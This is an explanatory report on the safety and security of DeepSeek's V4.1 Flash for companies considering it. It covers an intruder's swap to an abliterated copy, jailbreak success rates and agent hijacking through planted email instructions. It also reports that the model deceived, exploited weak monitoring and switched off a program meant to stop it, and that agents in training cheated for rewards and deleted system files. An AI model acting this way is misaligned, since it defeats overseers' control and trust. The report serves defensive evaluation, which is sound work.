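An incident in November shows that a host can also add risks. For 53 hours from November 8, customers of the hosting company Prime Intellect who requested V4.1 Flash could receive answers from a different model. An intruder had replaced one deployment with an "abliterated" copy, whose weights someone had altered so that it would stop refusing requests. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* compares how often the two versions refused prompts from three standard tests of harmful requests:

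| Test | Original model refused | Altered copy refused |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |

Prime Intellect contacted the affected customers and found no evidence that the intruder had recorded their prompts or the answers.

The altered copy did as well as the original on two ability tests, GPQA Diamond and τ-bench, so a company that checked only its success rate on ordinary tasks would not have noticed the swap. A weekly check should include some requests the model ought to refuse.

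The intruder didn't have to alter the model, because someone had already published abliterated weights, which are edited to suppress refusals. Refusals therefore offer little protection against people who can run the model themselves. They are still useful in a company's own product, where customers can't replace the weights.

### How easily can users get around the refusals?

The original model's results look good, but they don't cover jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The research organization FAR.AI tested jailbreaks on V4 Pro in May. According to its *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on V4 Pro.

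The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found weak safeguards in Chinese open models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested how several models, including DeepSeek V4, responded to sensitive biological questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American ones.

DeepSeek has published little about the safety of V4.1 Flash. Its technical report has no section on safety evaluation, and its launch announcement doesn't mention safety testing. DeepSeek commissioned an outside study of the August version of V4 Pro, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and says DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. That study came out only on November 26, so DeepSeek may still commission one for V4.1 Flash. In early December, CAISI's publication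 list at NIST, its parent agency, included no evaluation of V4.1 Flash.

Political censorship is another property of the weights. Earlier DeepSeek models refused some questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, or answered with the Chinese government's position. V4.1 Flash may behave differently. A company using it for news, education or research on China should test it on such questions in every language its users will use, since answers can vary by language.

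### Can an attacker take over its agents?

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a company may ask an agent to summarize its inbox, and one of the emails may contain an instruction to forward confidential files. This risk matters especially for V4.1 Flash because DeepSeek designed it for agents.

Judging from CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 was probably easier to hijack than American closed models, but the results don't show whether V4.1 Flash has improved. CAISI tested the models in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks with four malicious goals, then reused the most effective ones for each model in new scenarios. It also had an automated system develop attacks tailored to each model. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably more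 robust than the other open models, including DeepSeek V4. The American closed models withstood more of the tailored attacks than GLM-5.2 did.

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In October, the Chinese safety group Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's latest model, probably V4.1 Flash judging by the date, and found stronger safety controls than in earlier versions. However, Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that on long tasks the model sometimes obeyed instructions to deceive. It could also exploit weak monitoring and switch off a program designed to stop it.

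*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes related behaviour during training. Agents frequently tried to earn rewards by cheating, and some exploited known security flaws in their test environments. Others deleted important system files, apparently by accident. In response, DeepSeek restricted what each agent could reach on its machine and on the network. Companies should do the same, and require a person's approval before an agent makes a payment, deletes data or sends anything outside the company.

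### How good is the model at hacking?

DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash set a new record for open models on cybersecurity tasks. In CyberGym, an agent gets a description of a known software flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. SEC-Bench Pro also tests work on software flaws. In ExploitGym, the agent must take the harder next step of building a working attack that uses the flaw. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed in DeepSeek's tests.

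| Model | CyberGym | SEC-Bench Pro | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash | 88.1 | 62.8 | 15.3 |
| V4 Flash | 76.7 | 30.9 | 1.8 |
| V4 Pro | 83.3 | 56.4 | 5.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | – | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5 | 74.3 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 22.1 |

V4.1 Flash is much better at triggering known flaws than at the harder task of building attacks. But it scores more than eight times as high as V4 Flash on ExploitGym, which tests attack building, so that skill is improving quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol still completes more than twice as many ExploitGym tasks as V4.1 Flash.

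The tests DeepSeek reports may make its models look more capable than they are. When CAISI evaluated V4 Pro in April, the model did worse on CAISI's tests than on the ones DeepSeek had reported. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's success rate on a set of difficult hacking puzzles at 32%, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The security company Enclave tested V4.1 Flash on 11 targets with a security flaw and four on which the flaw had been fixed. Tsarimi (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* that the model ran its own code on all 11 and on none of the four, for $4.65. When Enclave checked every command, it found that only six of the attacks had followed the planned route. The other five were real break-ins by routes Enclave had not expected, so the score partly reflects weaknesses in the test. The test was also small, and it doesn't show that the model could break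 into a well-defended company.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran larger tests on V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. AISI also had V4 Pro attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older. The network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

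According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task during testing, but AISI got around this by asking again.

Criminals may already be using DeepSeek's models. In late September and early October, hackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that officials suspect the hackers used a Chinese tool called Artex AI. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that a DeepSeek model powered the tool. The model could be any of several versions, so the case isn't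 evidence about V4.1 Flash in particular.

### The case for and against releasing the weights

DeepSeek cannot monitor the use of downloaded copies of V4.1 Flash, ban their users, repair weak safeguards in them or withdraw them. A company can do all of this if it offers a model only through its own service. If someone discovers a dangerous use of V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek can publish a safer version, but the old weights will still work.

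DeepSeek released the weights of V4.1 Flash on launch day, although the model scored slightly higher than Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on the two cybersecurity tests that have results for both. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic go further and require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models, DeepLearning.AI notes in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

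Openness also helps defenders. A hospital or bank can use the model to look for flaws in code it isn't allowed to send to an outside company. The supplier can't withdraw or change the model while the security team depends on it. Outside researchers can study the weights directly, and UK AISI uses open models for some of its safety research. The low price helps small organizations that could not otherwise afford to check all their software.

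Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how quickly defenders act. AISI estimated in July that open models trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders with access to the closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. The release of V4.1 Flash probably added only modestly to the danger, because GLM-5.3's weights had already been public for about two weeks. But V4.1 Flash costs much less to use, which matters to an attacker who wants to try many targets.

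### The dispute over copying American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it to make a small model imitate a larger one of their own. American AI companies' terms of use forbid using their models' outputs to build competing models.

Shortly before V4.1 Flash came out, three US security agencies began treating distillation as a security threat. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say the companies hid their requests behind intermediaries. They also say DeepSeek used the material to help train R1 and V3, and that its stated training cost of $5.6 million is misleading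 because it leaves out the value of that material.

The agencies say DeepSeek copied the models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025. Neither model could have helped train the original R1, which came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates to V3, or the agencies may have the period wrong.

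The accusation against DeepSeek doesn't mention V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek did use distillation in the model's last training stage, but its method needs the teacher model's probability for every possible next token. American companies don't provide these probabilities through their APIs, so the teachers in that stage were almost certainly models DeepSeek could run itself. DeepSeek could still have used American models' outputs earlier in training.

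China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese AI companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The advisory does not forbid anyone to use DeepSeek's models, and its recommendations are for American AI companies, but one of those recommendations could affect ordinary customers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies want providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A company that sends thousands of automated test prompts to an American model, perhaps to compare it with V4.1 Flash, could be mistaken for a distiller and get worse answers. It can reduce that risk by telling the provider about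 the test in advance.

The larger risk for DeepSeek's customers is a later ban. The House committees compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove and replace. They warn that replacing an AI model can take months and that copies are hard to trace once companies have modified and renamed them. A company that adopts V4.1 Flash should therefore keep a list of every product that contains it or a model derived from it.
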